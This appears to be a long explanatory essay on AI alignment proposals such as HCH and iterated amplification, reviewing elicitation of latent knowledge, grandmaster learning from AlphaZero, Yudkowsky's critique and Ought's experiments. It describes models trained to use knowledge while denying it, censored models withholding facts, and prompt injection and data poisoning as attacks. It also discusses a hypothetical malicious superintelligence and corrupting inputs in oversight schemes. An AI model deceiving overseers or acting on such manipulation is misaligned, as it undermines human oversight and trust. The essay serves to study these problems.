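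In 2021, Christiano and others restated the problem as eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that a "direct translator" reports what a model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. A human simulator would be a convincing but wrong bridging hypothesis. It connects the model's variables to what people would believe about Alice, so it fits any record written by people who had only seen and heard her.

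*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with feedback of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This again relies on transfer from real evaluators to a hypothetical one.

There is good evidence that models contain knowledge that their outputs don't show. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the network's output was wrong. If researchers fit the probe using questions with known answers, they still can't be sure it works on questions whose answers are unknown.

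In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third adapted its advice to the user's gender, which it had inferred from its training examples. The researchers then used techniques to help a smaller model guess each secret. With direct questions about the secret, the best techniques were those that altered the text the trained model had to continue. They succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but worked much less well for the secret word. Techniques that examined the network's internal activity usually helped too, but not as much.

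In that experiment, the researchers planted the secrets themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models that Chinese companies had already trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The test had 90 questions and over 1,500 facts, obtained from an uncensored model and checked with another model. Over ten attempts at each question, one of the Qwen3 models produced 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers to unrelated questions, it produced 73%. This training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must have had the additional facts already.

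None of the techniques eliminated false answers, but the censored models were surprisingly good at identifying them. When the researchers showed a model its own answer, said another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the model did nearly as well as an uncensored one.

Both experiments show that a model can hold facts it doesn't state, and that fairly simple methods can bring out many of them. Neither shows people learning anything new, because the researchers needed to know the facts to score the answers. The censored facts were also relatively easy to recover, because people had written about Tiananmen Square in ordinary sentences and the model could already produce such sentences when nothing suppressed them. There may be no sentence that describes how a network recognises huskies.

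*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the case where people don't know the answers. Its method has a model label a set of examples, searches for the labels that fit together best, and trains the model on them. On three tests, which involved checking mathematical solutions, avoiding common misconceptions and judging replies to instructions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. On tasks where the model was far better than people, the method worked significantly better than training on human labels.

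This is useful evidence that a model's own consistency can be a better guide to what it knows than people's answers. But a sensible, mistaken person's beliefs can be consistent too, so the method might find a human simulator instead of a direct translator. Even when the labels are right, people who use them may not learn why, just as the dog labellers would not learn why from a trained network.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

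Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people something that only a machine had learned. They started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, hoping that these would involve advanced ideas. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it chose, z⁺, with its activity along ones it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

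v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a vector measures something that the chosen continuation has at least as much of throughout as the alternative, and the researchers treated it as a candidate concept. Many candidates were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position. To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the moves in a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

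The students were four top grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
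|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, worse on 2 and the same on 3.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four new ones after studying.

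The study is small and had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players this experienced. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The changes are whole numbers and include eight rises and two falls, so the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but it's less certain than the published standard error suggests.

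Even so, this is the best evidence here that people can learn something from a network that no person knew before. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as one might learn to recognise a husky, so nobody had to put the knowledge into words. The researchers did describe a few concepts, but warned that the descriptions might not capture them fully. This could be a problem for HCH, because a copy who had learned a concept from examples could pass the puzzles up to its parent but might not be able to explain what they had in common.

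The lesson from chess was also unusually easy to trust, because AlphaZero wins games and a grandmaster who doubts one of its moves can play out the consequences. There is no such test for a claim about what Alice is thinking.

### Testing what comes out

Biology and medicine fall in between, because researchers can test many claims by collecting more data. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an algorithm that researchers extracted from the part of a network, trained on biological data, that represents how blood cells develop. They reported that the algorithm was competitive with existing methods and that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before by examining a large pretrained network. The algorithm works outside the network, so other scientists can test it without trusting the network.

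*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical records and other clinical data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It matches these features to standard clinical concepts and evaluates whether the features could help with scientific discovery, such as finding early signs of disease. The matching is a search for bridging hypotheses. It can express a discovery only in terms that doctors already use, but a link between two familiar concepts can still be new.

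Attempts to draw knowledge out of trained models have had mixed results overall. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes some success in finding biological concepts inside networks trained on proteins, but argues that these methods explain the model rather than the world. For example, a network trained on hospital records might predict deaths from the hour a doctor ordered a test, because doctors order tests at night for patients who worry them. A correct explanation of the network would then teach people about doctors' habits but nothing about the disease. Casademunt and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on their censored models and found that most of the features only tracked particular words.

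A tree of reasoners could use these methods to get ideas and then test them. In the hospital example, a network trained on all 10,000 records, including addresses and dates, might learn the household effect without anyone suggesting it. If an interpretability tool found a feature that responded to couples who took the drug in the same week, the copies could count how many of those couples recovered, without having to trust the network or the tool. They could do this because people can look up households and dates in the records. If the feature depended on a subtle combination of forty measurements that no doctor has a name for, the copies could still check whether it predicted recovery, but they would have another computation that works without their understanding why.

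## Whether understanding can be divided among short-lived reasoners

Some critics think that in any advanced subject, an HCH tree would end up relying on computations nobody in it can explain, even without a trained network to consult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this at length in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what the tree would look like before training compressed it into a model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody having any idea of the whole.

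Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room produces fluent Chinese. The room may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Yudkowsky thought the people in the tree would be similarly unable to act on their good intentions. People can apply their values only to what they understand, so a tree that understands more than its members doesn't automatically share their values.

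### An invention too big for one day

Yudkowsky made the objection concrete by asking how the copies in the tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks, if each copy is clever but starts out knowing only arithmetic. A copy could get as far as understanding algebra in a day, and then its time is up. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and it helps to know how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The Hessian is the full table of those changes, and it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Hessian-free optimization uses the information in the table without writing it all out.

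He chose this example because it has no everyday metaphor. Someone who doesn't know calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but no such comparison would let them use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if a good comparison existed, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The copies could still succeed by following rules. If each one acted as a component of a computer, together they could run an intelligent program that invents the method. Yudkowsky compared a copy in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Like the dog, the copy couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil. Yudkowsky doubts that people can divide the work and still understand what they are doing, so the proof that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition doesn't resolve his objection.

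He was somewhat less worried about a civilization of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things, though it could still go wrong. But as he understood the proposal, each person could work for only a day, because training needed more examples than people could provide if each one took a month.

Christiano posed much the same problem in 2016. Copies of a person who has never studied calculus, each lasting only a day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approaches need at least one copy to understand the theory, but perhaps nothing you could show a person would teach it to them in a day. If so, the understanding has to be spread across many copies, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He said this sounded like a hard problem, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly didn't address it.

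If no such group could write the textbook, the task would reveal what he called an obstruction, a way to sort systems into a weaker and a stronger set such that amplifying a system from the weaker set never gives a result as good as a system in the stronger set. Further rounds of training wouldn't help, since each would start and end in the weaker set.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. The rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside test of whether each round of training has improved the program. A network that could judge moves only by its own opinion might stop improving, however long it ran. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that people, even those with little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers. For empirical questions, data can provide part of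 the missing outside test. For example, a theory of the planets that gets last year's positions wrong is a bad theory even if the reasoners in the tree find it convincing.

### A life spent catching up

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that short-lived copies could accumulate knowledge. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match a single scientist working for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, but was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, even though they would have about 19 million years of thinking time in total, ten thousand times as much as the week-long scientists. The commenter also doubted that ten million ten-minute scientists, with a combined 190 years, could do what one scientist does in a week, unless they acted as "human transistors".

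Every new scientist has to learn what the earlier ones found before adding to it. If this takes two days, a scientist with a week has five days left for new work, but a scientist with ten minutes has none, and hiring more of them doesn't change that. Another commenter could easily imagine that even a week would be too short for the creative science and engineering that people most want help with, because each scientist would spend the whole week learning the earlier work.

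Vaniver (2019), who had earlier described a tree proving a conjecture through lemmas, argued that some projects have too much going on at once to write down and hand over. If every answer must be short enough to write in ten minutes, nobody in the tree can write 300 pages of detailed instructions. Copies could assemble the instructions from reports written below them, but nobody would read the whole thing, and rubbish could travel up the tree unnoticed.

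Vaniver also objected to the shape of the tree, in which the person working on a car's brakes can't talk to the person working on its wheels. A car designer sketches each part, then revises it after learning what the other parts require. Copies can rerun each other's branches, as Christiano suggested, but a design that goes through fifty revisions would need many reruns. Shared memory would help, and Christiano's most general scheme from 2016 gave copies a large external memory on which they could run programs. Vaniver thought this would weaken one of the tree's main attractions, that people can read every message between its members. With shared memory, one copy can affect another without sending it a message.

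The reasoners in a tree that needs calculus also have to recognise a better way of thinking when they find one. Vaniver pointed out that people can find out how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, but that it's much harder to learn which style of thinking gives the best estimates. If the reasoners ask whether they split up a question well, they will judge by the habits they already have.

### Knowing a theory without holding it

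Christiano replied that a tree can use a theory even if none of its members knows all of it. For example, copies could pass around a reference to "the theory that reality is the only object satisfying both A and B", with one copy responsible for A and another for B. He claimed that anything people can formalize can be divided this way. On this view, a trained scientist's intuition is a quick way to reach conclusions that would take much longer to reach by formal steps.

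Calculus shows what he had in mind. Suppose a copy who knows only algebra has to find the derivative of x³(x² + 1), and has a written rule for powers and another for products. It sends x³ to one assistant, who applies the rule for powers and returns 3x². Another assistant returns 2x for x² + 1. The copy applies the rule for products:

3x²(x² + 1) + x³ · 2x = 5x⁴ + 3x²

So far, this could be Yudkowsky's dog at the computer. A further assistant can check what the answer means. At x = 1, the formula gives 8. When x goes from 1 to 1.01, the original expression rises from 2 to about 2.0813, a slope of about 8.13. With a step of 0.001, the slope is about 8.01. Someone who has never heard of calculus can see that the rules give steepness, and can tell the copy above why anyone would want to know it.

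Christiano needs explanations like this to exist at every level, so that someone can always ask what a piece is for and get an answer in terms they understand. That seems plausible for subjects people have already formalized, because textbook writers have done much of the work. It's less clear for a subject that the tree has to invent, since somebody must think of the rules before anyone can pass them on. Where a human scientist would rely on a stroke of insight, Christiano suggested that copies could make many proposals, at random if necessary, and other copies could judge them. A commenter objected that this gave up any hope of matching the speed of other methods. Christiano answered that the imagined tree doesn't need to be fast, because only the trained model has to compete. (A powerful search might also find proposals that fool the judges, which is a matter for the disputes about trust.)

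Critics also make a more general version of the objection, that some computations presumably can't be done if the intermediate results have to fit into a short-lived person's notes every few steps. Sharing the notes among many people lets more information through, but each person still sees only a little of it. In the extreme case, each copy of the person imitates a single logic gate, and the tree can compute anything without anyone in it understanding what it's computing.

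Critics also point to bureaucracies, since people already work in hierarchies. A government's intelligence services, much like HCH, exist to support the decisions of a few people at the top. Nobody at the top can write instructions that cover every strange case, so judges and officials lower down have to fill in the gaps. Copies of one person would at least share the same aims, which should remove a lot of office politics. But even honest colleagues who want the same thing can spend hours explaining what problems a change would cause in their own part of the work. In HCH's favor, companies routinely make things that no employee could make alone. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that companies are usually only moderately misaligned, because executives understand the whole picture fairly well.

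### The skill that only one brain can run

Christiano credited Wei Dai, a regular commenter on his work, with a tight argument that some abilities can't be divided. Someone who has practised a task for years may have learned a good method that they can use only by working on the kind of input they practised with. For example, a translator who handles whole sentences well may do badly if the work is split among copies of the translator who each see only two words. Scientific judgement could be similar if a scientist has to have an entire hypothesis in mind to see what's wrong with it.

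Christiano accepted the argument but answered that the tree could relearn such a skill from data, just as it could forgotten facts. For translation, he thought it would be acceptable for the tree to consult outside translators if it knew how to use their work safely.

Christiano was more ambitious about vision. He described three rounds of a game, based on an idea of Geoffrey Irving's, in which two debaters tried to convince a judge about what was in a picture. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. If the other disputes the ears, the first might say that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify pictures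 by following the same steps in reverse.

The game suggests that a chain of simple claims can connect pixels to cats. But the debaters could see the whole picture, so they knew at once that the ears were worth mentioning. A tree starting from pixels would have to find the ears among all the other pairs of lines that meet at an angle. It could learn this from enough labelled pictures, but then it would need to rebuild something like a visual system in explicit steps, and each step might not make sense to the person carrying it out.

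### Ramanujan and the house on the long street

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for sudden insights that he couldn't easily explain. One of Christiano's readers asked whether HCH could match a theorem-proving program that reasoned as Ramanujan did. HCH would have to do so to meet the standard of ascription universality. The reader accepted that explicit reasoning can check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them, but saw no reason to think it could have produced them.

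In a well-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The task was to find the house for which the house numbers on one side add up to the same total as those on the other. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for every possible length of street. He said he had known the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem.

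One commenter thought that such stories exaggerate the mystery. If the street has N houses and the house is number n, the condition works out as n² = N(N + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2N + 1)² − 2(2n)² = 1

This is an example of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and eventually 577/408. The last fraction gives 2N + 1 = 577 and 2n = 408, so the house is number 204 on a street of 288. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could reduce the puzzle to Pell's equation within a minute and would think of continued fractions almost immediately.

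A tree of people who know only arithmetic could also find the house. It could give each of 451 copies one possible length for the street and ask whether N(N + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only the copy with 288 would say yes. This fits Christiano's view of intuition as a shortcut, but the copies would have missed the more general result that one fraction solves every street. If they searched up to 2,000 houses, they would find streets of 1, 8, 49, 288 and 1,681 houses, and one copy might notice that each number is six times the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 2. They could then predict the next street, of 9,800 houses, without knowing why the pattern holds.

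Ramanujan also seems to have worked out more on paper than the stories suggest. When G. H. Hardy remarked that his taxi's number, 1729, was dull, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. Bruce Berndt, who has proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to England. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan thought through or worked out every step of his results.

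This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but the commenter attributed his speed to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. No copy with only a single day has had that practice. The tree would have to rely on search or written advice instead of his trained sense of what to try, and Ramanujan left little such advice.

The effort this takes might also grow very quickly. Christiano had assumed that if a program does something HCH could do with a budget of N, then HCH with a budget of k × N would know at least as much as the program, for some modest k. Another participant in the discussion doubted this for a program that reasoned like Ramanujan. To work out why its hunches were good, the tree might first need a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and developing that theory could take far more than k times the program's own effort. Someone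 else suggested just treating a program as suspect if the tree couldn't understand it within the budget.

### Ten minutes, one step or 650 characters

Rohin Shah, summarizing the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, but he was optimistic that experiments would show whether they can. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up a task like designing Hessian-free optimization without acting as transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader checked two years later, the demonstrations hadn't arrived. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, but said it had been much slower than he'd hoped.

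Ought ran most of the experiments. Its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, said that in the early ones, small groups of people who already knew the research tried out the method. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, and the judges could read only 650 characters at a time, about a short paragraph. Ought had also changed the task from solving a problem in pieces to judging an expert's work in pieces. Christiano had recommended a similar change in 2016 because he thought evaluating an argument involves most of the same difficulties and is easier to study.

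Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a January 2020 technical report on the most clearly described of these experiments. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and had to decide whether it was valid. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* explains that this exposed some of the bad arguments, because the arguments for false claims contained implausible steps. But the participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

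This is discouraging for a tree with ten levels. If each judge were right about 90% of steps, independently of the others, they would judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only 59% of the time. More judges per step could reduce random mistakes, but would help less if the step was unclear without its context. Ought hoped that larger trees, better guidelines and other kinds of evidence would improve the results.

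*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a separate experiment in which people took turns of about ten minutes on mathematical programming problems. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The participant also said that the experience had changed how they documented their own projects, so that they could resume work on them faster. A primality test is easy to hand over because programmers already have a name for it and agree on what it should do, which was not true of Hessian-free optimization before somebody invented it.

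None of these results comes close to refuting HCH. Christiano did point out that getting people to do a task together is easier than designing an amplification procedure that can do it, so if no arrangement of people could manage a task, amplification couldn't either. But nobody can try every arrangement, and supporters always expected to need far bigger trees than volunteers could fill. Ought aimed at ambitious tasks, such as having people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read, because success would have been impressive, though failure would have meant much less. One could believe that amplification works and still doubt that anyone will ever demonstrate it with human participants.

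A study that borrowed the name "amplification" had better results, but it tested forecasting. Two groups predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a generalist researcher known for checking the claims in books, would conclude about statements on the Industrial Revolution. One statement was that Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than the rest of Europe did. Van Nostrand evaluated only a random sample, but the forecasters didn't know which statements would be in it, so they had reason to take all of them seriously.

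On average, the combined prediction of forecasters from communities close to the organizers scored about as well as giving 70% to a yes-or-no outcome that then happened. Paid workers from an online platform scored about as badly as giving 5% to such an outcome, and so did Van Nostrand's own guesses before she did the research. Per unit of money or time, the community forecasters reduced uncertainty about 72% as much as paying Van Nostrand directly would have, while the paid workers made things worse. Van Nostrand had seen some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions, which could have inflated the agreement between their predictions and her conclusions.

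This resembles distillation more than decomposition, because the forecasters learned to predict a labor-intensive judgement with less work, and nobody had to split that judgement into pieces. It's mildly useful evidence that outsiders can anticipate an expert's conclusions, at least if the organizers choose the outsiders well.

### Teams with a proof checker

AI agents have since divided up far larger projects than Ought's participants attempted. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups (algebraic descriptions of symmetry). The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, which would take 150 days to read at 100 pages a day. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

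So short-lived reasoners can complete a project that none of them could read in one sitting. This supports Christiano's claim that people can divide up whatever they can formalize, and it counts against the idea that someone must always hold the whole project in mind. But the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a shared database, which is closer to the shared memory Vaniver discussed than to HCH.

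But unlike Yudkowsky's copies, who start with arithmetic, each of these agents had learned advanced mathematics in training, so it only had to catch up on the project. Mathematicians had also already found the proofs and divided them into lemmas. The agents' success is much weaker evidence about whether copies who had never met calculus could invent it.

Computer-checked mathematics also makes it unusually easy to pass on results. Other agents can use a lemma knowing only its statement. They don't have to read its proof, however long, because the checker has already accepted it. Combining a thousand checked lemmas makes them no less reliable. People who want to know what the team has achieved can study the final theorem and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. This largely answers Yudkowsky's worry about whether anyone understands what the whole system is doing.

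Empirical work has no checker of this kind. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a benchmark, SciResearch-Eval, in which an agent must measure a material's thermal properties by heating it and fitting a simulation of how heat spreads. The agent designs its own experiments, and the simulator it receives may be too coarse or have the physics wrong. The agent reports each property with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the benchmark scores these ranges against the exact answers.

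Suppose ten reasoners each measured one property and passed only a range up to a parent, and each range had a 95% chance of being right. If their errors were independent, all ten ranges would be right only about 60% of the time, even if every reasoner did the job properly. If they all used the same faulty simulator, all ten could be wrong. One of them might have noticed that the simulation fitted badly towards the end of each run, but a parent who received only the ranges wouldn't know to ask about it.

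## Whether information from outside can be trusted

A shared faulty simulator can mislead honest reasoners. In a closed tree, where nobody looks anything up, a shared mistake can come only from the person whose copies fill the tree. If that person is careful and well-meaning, there is some reason to hope that the tree will be too. An open tree also depends on whoever wrote, selected or altered the pages, records and instrument readings that its members use.

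### Four kinds of bad input

Some bad inputs are honest errors. If a clerk types the solubility of salt in water as 36 grams per litre instead of 360, a copy who trusts the figure will conclude that sugar is about 56 times as soluble as salt, instead of about six. A second source would usually expose the error, because another clerk is unlikely to make the same mistake.

Selective supply is harder to notice, because every page can be accurate. Suppose a drug cures 50% of patients, 100 hospitals each try it on 100 people, and a search engine shows only the ten best results. By luck alone, those ten hospitals will report an average cure rate of about 59%. A tree that uses their results to compare a cure rate of 60% with one of 50% will favour 60% by millions to one. This can happen without anyone intending it, since people may link to good news more often.

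Other text is written to steer whoever reads it. It might be a clever but wrong argument, a threat, or an instruction that a language model mistakes for one from its user, which security researchers call prompt injection.

Someone may also tamper with data before a model learns from it. In the earlier hospital example, changing about 400 of the 10,000 records from "recovered" to "not recovered" would tie the two hypotheses. The margin between the two guides to dog breeds was much smaller, at 7, so three falsely labelled photographs of huskies on grass would put the white-pixel rule ahead of the sensible guide. Like an outdated figure, a false answer can then pass from one round of training to the next.

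### One bad leaf among 10,000

Suppose a tree has 10,000 leaves, each with a 0.001 chance of reporting something false, and one false report can spoil the final answer. If the leaves err independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

so the tree almost certainly fails. Now suppose three leaves answer each question and their parent takes the majority. At least two of the three have to go wrong together, which happens with probability of about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Over 10,000 questions, the chance of failure falls to about 3%.

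A tree with a billion leaf questions would still get about 3,000 of them wrong. Taking a majority of three majorities, which uses nine leaves per question, could bring the tree's chance of failure back down to about 3%. Independent errors therefore take fairly little extra work to remove.

Voting among three leaves doesn't help if they have all read the same false page. Even if only a tenth of each leaf's errors come from a page that all three have read, the chance of failure over 10,000 questions is about 64%, and adding more voters who have read that page would hardly lower it. Copies of one person or one model are likely to choose the same pages, since they type similar queries and trust similar sources.

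Some questions are less fragile. If a leaf in the hospital example reported no cures instead of 59, the total evidence for the 60% cure rate would fall from 161 to 137, which is still overwhelming. But one false lemma can ruin a proof, and one false report can ruin a search for a single dangerous side effect. The damage also depends on what a leaf may send. A leaf that can return only a whole number from 0 to 100 can do limited damage to a count, but one that returns free text might persuade its parent to ignore the other leaves.

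### Voting among copies

Christiano calls a copy corrigible if it makes an honest effort to help the group, including by noticing and correcting mistakes. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A tree of 1.1 billion copies that each live for a day would contain about 1,100 in that state. He uses the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining copies that are probably corrigible into a group that is more likely to be corrigible.

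In his proposed method, three agents talk for a while and each suggests an action. Each then approves or rejects every suggestion, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If two agents are bad, the method fails, but that is rare. If only one is bad, the method works only if the other two recognise good suggestions more often than chance.

Taking a majority of three agents is harder than taking a majority of three calculators, which should all display the same number. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree, nothing reduces the chance of a bad answer below 1%. On a long task, the group may also commit to one agent's plan, which the other two don't understand well enough to continue if that agent fails. Working out a shared plan first would leave less time for the task. The method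 also assumes that the agents are about equally able. Two honest people are probably no match for a malicious superintelligence in a three-way discussion.

Larger trees also create more chances to fail, so the method has to remove errors faster than growth adds them. Suppose each copy fails 0.1% of the time and a group depends on ten copies, any of which can spoil the result. The group fails about 1% of the time. If three such groups vote, and the groups that haven't failed always recognise each other, the failure rate falls to about 0.03%, below the single copy's 0.1%. But if each copy fails 1% of the time, the same process raises the failure rate to about 2.6%, and repeating it raises the rate further. With groups of ten and three votes, the process reduces errors only if each copy's failure rate starts below about one in 300.

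None of this helps against an input that reliably makes a copy behave badly. *Universality and security amplification* points out that showing ten copies of Christiano the same corrupting argument produces ten copies who behave badly.

### Smaller questions, fewer attacks

Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano's idea is to break a large input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To define "simple", he imagined picking questions at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. If μ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

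k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so a question that would take a trillion tries to hit upon is more complex than one that would take a thousand.

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. The group splits each question into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions of complexity k₀ or less. If k₀ is lower than k_A, the copies can split everything into pieces that are too simple to contain an attack. An attacker then needs a more complex input that can still do harm after the group has split it up. Treating the whole group as a single member of a larger group should increase the required complexity again, and repeating this step should eventually make attacks too complex for anyone to find.

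This requires subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano's imagined method spends half its time picking a question at random and then picking one of its N subquestions. The subquestion "when did this happen?" could arise from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, so it will tend to come up more often than either of those questions. For a subquestion Q′ whose possible parents are Q₁, Q₂ and so on,

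μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

With 16 subquestions per question, a subquestion Q′ counts as simpler than its parent if someone who sees only Q′ should give that parent a probability of at most 1/32. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected that someone could improve on it.

Christiano also had to argue that the basic questions are safe. One person who generates a question every 30 seconds can test about 200,000 a year, and ten people can test two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for trouble would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could check directly whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful person. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would begin.

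*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls this approach low-bandwidth oversight, because each copy may see only inputs from a limited set. A set of 10⁸ inputs could hold every two-word phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or roughly all the likely ten-word passages in ordinary English. A set of 10³⁰ could hold the likely passages of about 38 words. By this standard, the 650 characters that Ought's judges could read were far too many.

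Christiano's procedure for working within such limits is meta-execution. A copy receives a short message with pointers in place of its longer parts. For example, it might see "find the cost of [1] according to [2]", where [1] is a transit design and [2] is a contractor's report. It can open a pointer, create a new copy, send that copy a message containing more pointers, or reply. It could ask another copy for the table of costs in [2] without opening the report itself. That copy could ask a third for one row of the table. The top-level copy can get the number even though no copy has read the contractor's argument for choosing the expensive design.

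Christiano tested the idea on an imagined person who fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". If one copy sees only that a sentence is a list of words, and other copies each see one word, the group can work out what the sentence means without anyone reading the phrase. An attacker would have to create a situation where the copies put the phrase back together themselves.

Splitting up the words of a persuasive but wrong argument doesn't help, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano hoped that copies could judge its steps more abstractly, by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b]. A wrong argument might pass this test at every level of abstraction, but he found it hard to think of an example. He later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still thought the general approach was plausible.

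Safe members don't guarantee a safe group, either. One copy might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action is best according to the answer. Both questions sound harmless, but together they create a system that pursues a guess about somebody's values instead of cooperating with them. Christiano thought that the people in the tree would have to know enough to avoid such mistakes, and that this called for more theoretical work. (A tree that searches for explanations can also create dangers of its own, which are a separate subject.)

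### What nobody can see in six pixels

Low-bandwidth oversight makes the tree safer by preventing the person from using much of what they know. In pictures with 16 shades of grey, 10⁸ inputs are about enough to cover every arrangement of six pixels, and 10³⁰ would cover about 24. Nobody can recognise a husky in six pixels, so a trained labeller who might have told huskies from malamutes at a glance can't use that skill.

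Christiano accepts this loss. He describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, a tree that began with someone fluent in French might only be able to recommend a dictionary. He hopes the tree can still reason its way to any level of sophistication and relearn what it needs from outside.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggests a test of that hope. If the list of permitted inputs is finite, someone could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that many copies of that table could do science should have the same doubts about low-bandwidth oversight. The post adds that people first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the system then learns those steps rather than learning to reason from people in the usual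 sense.

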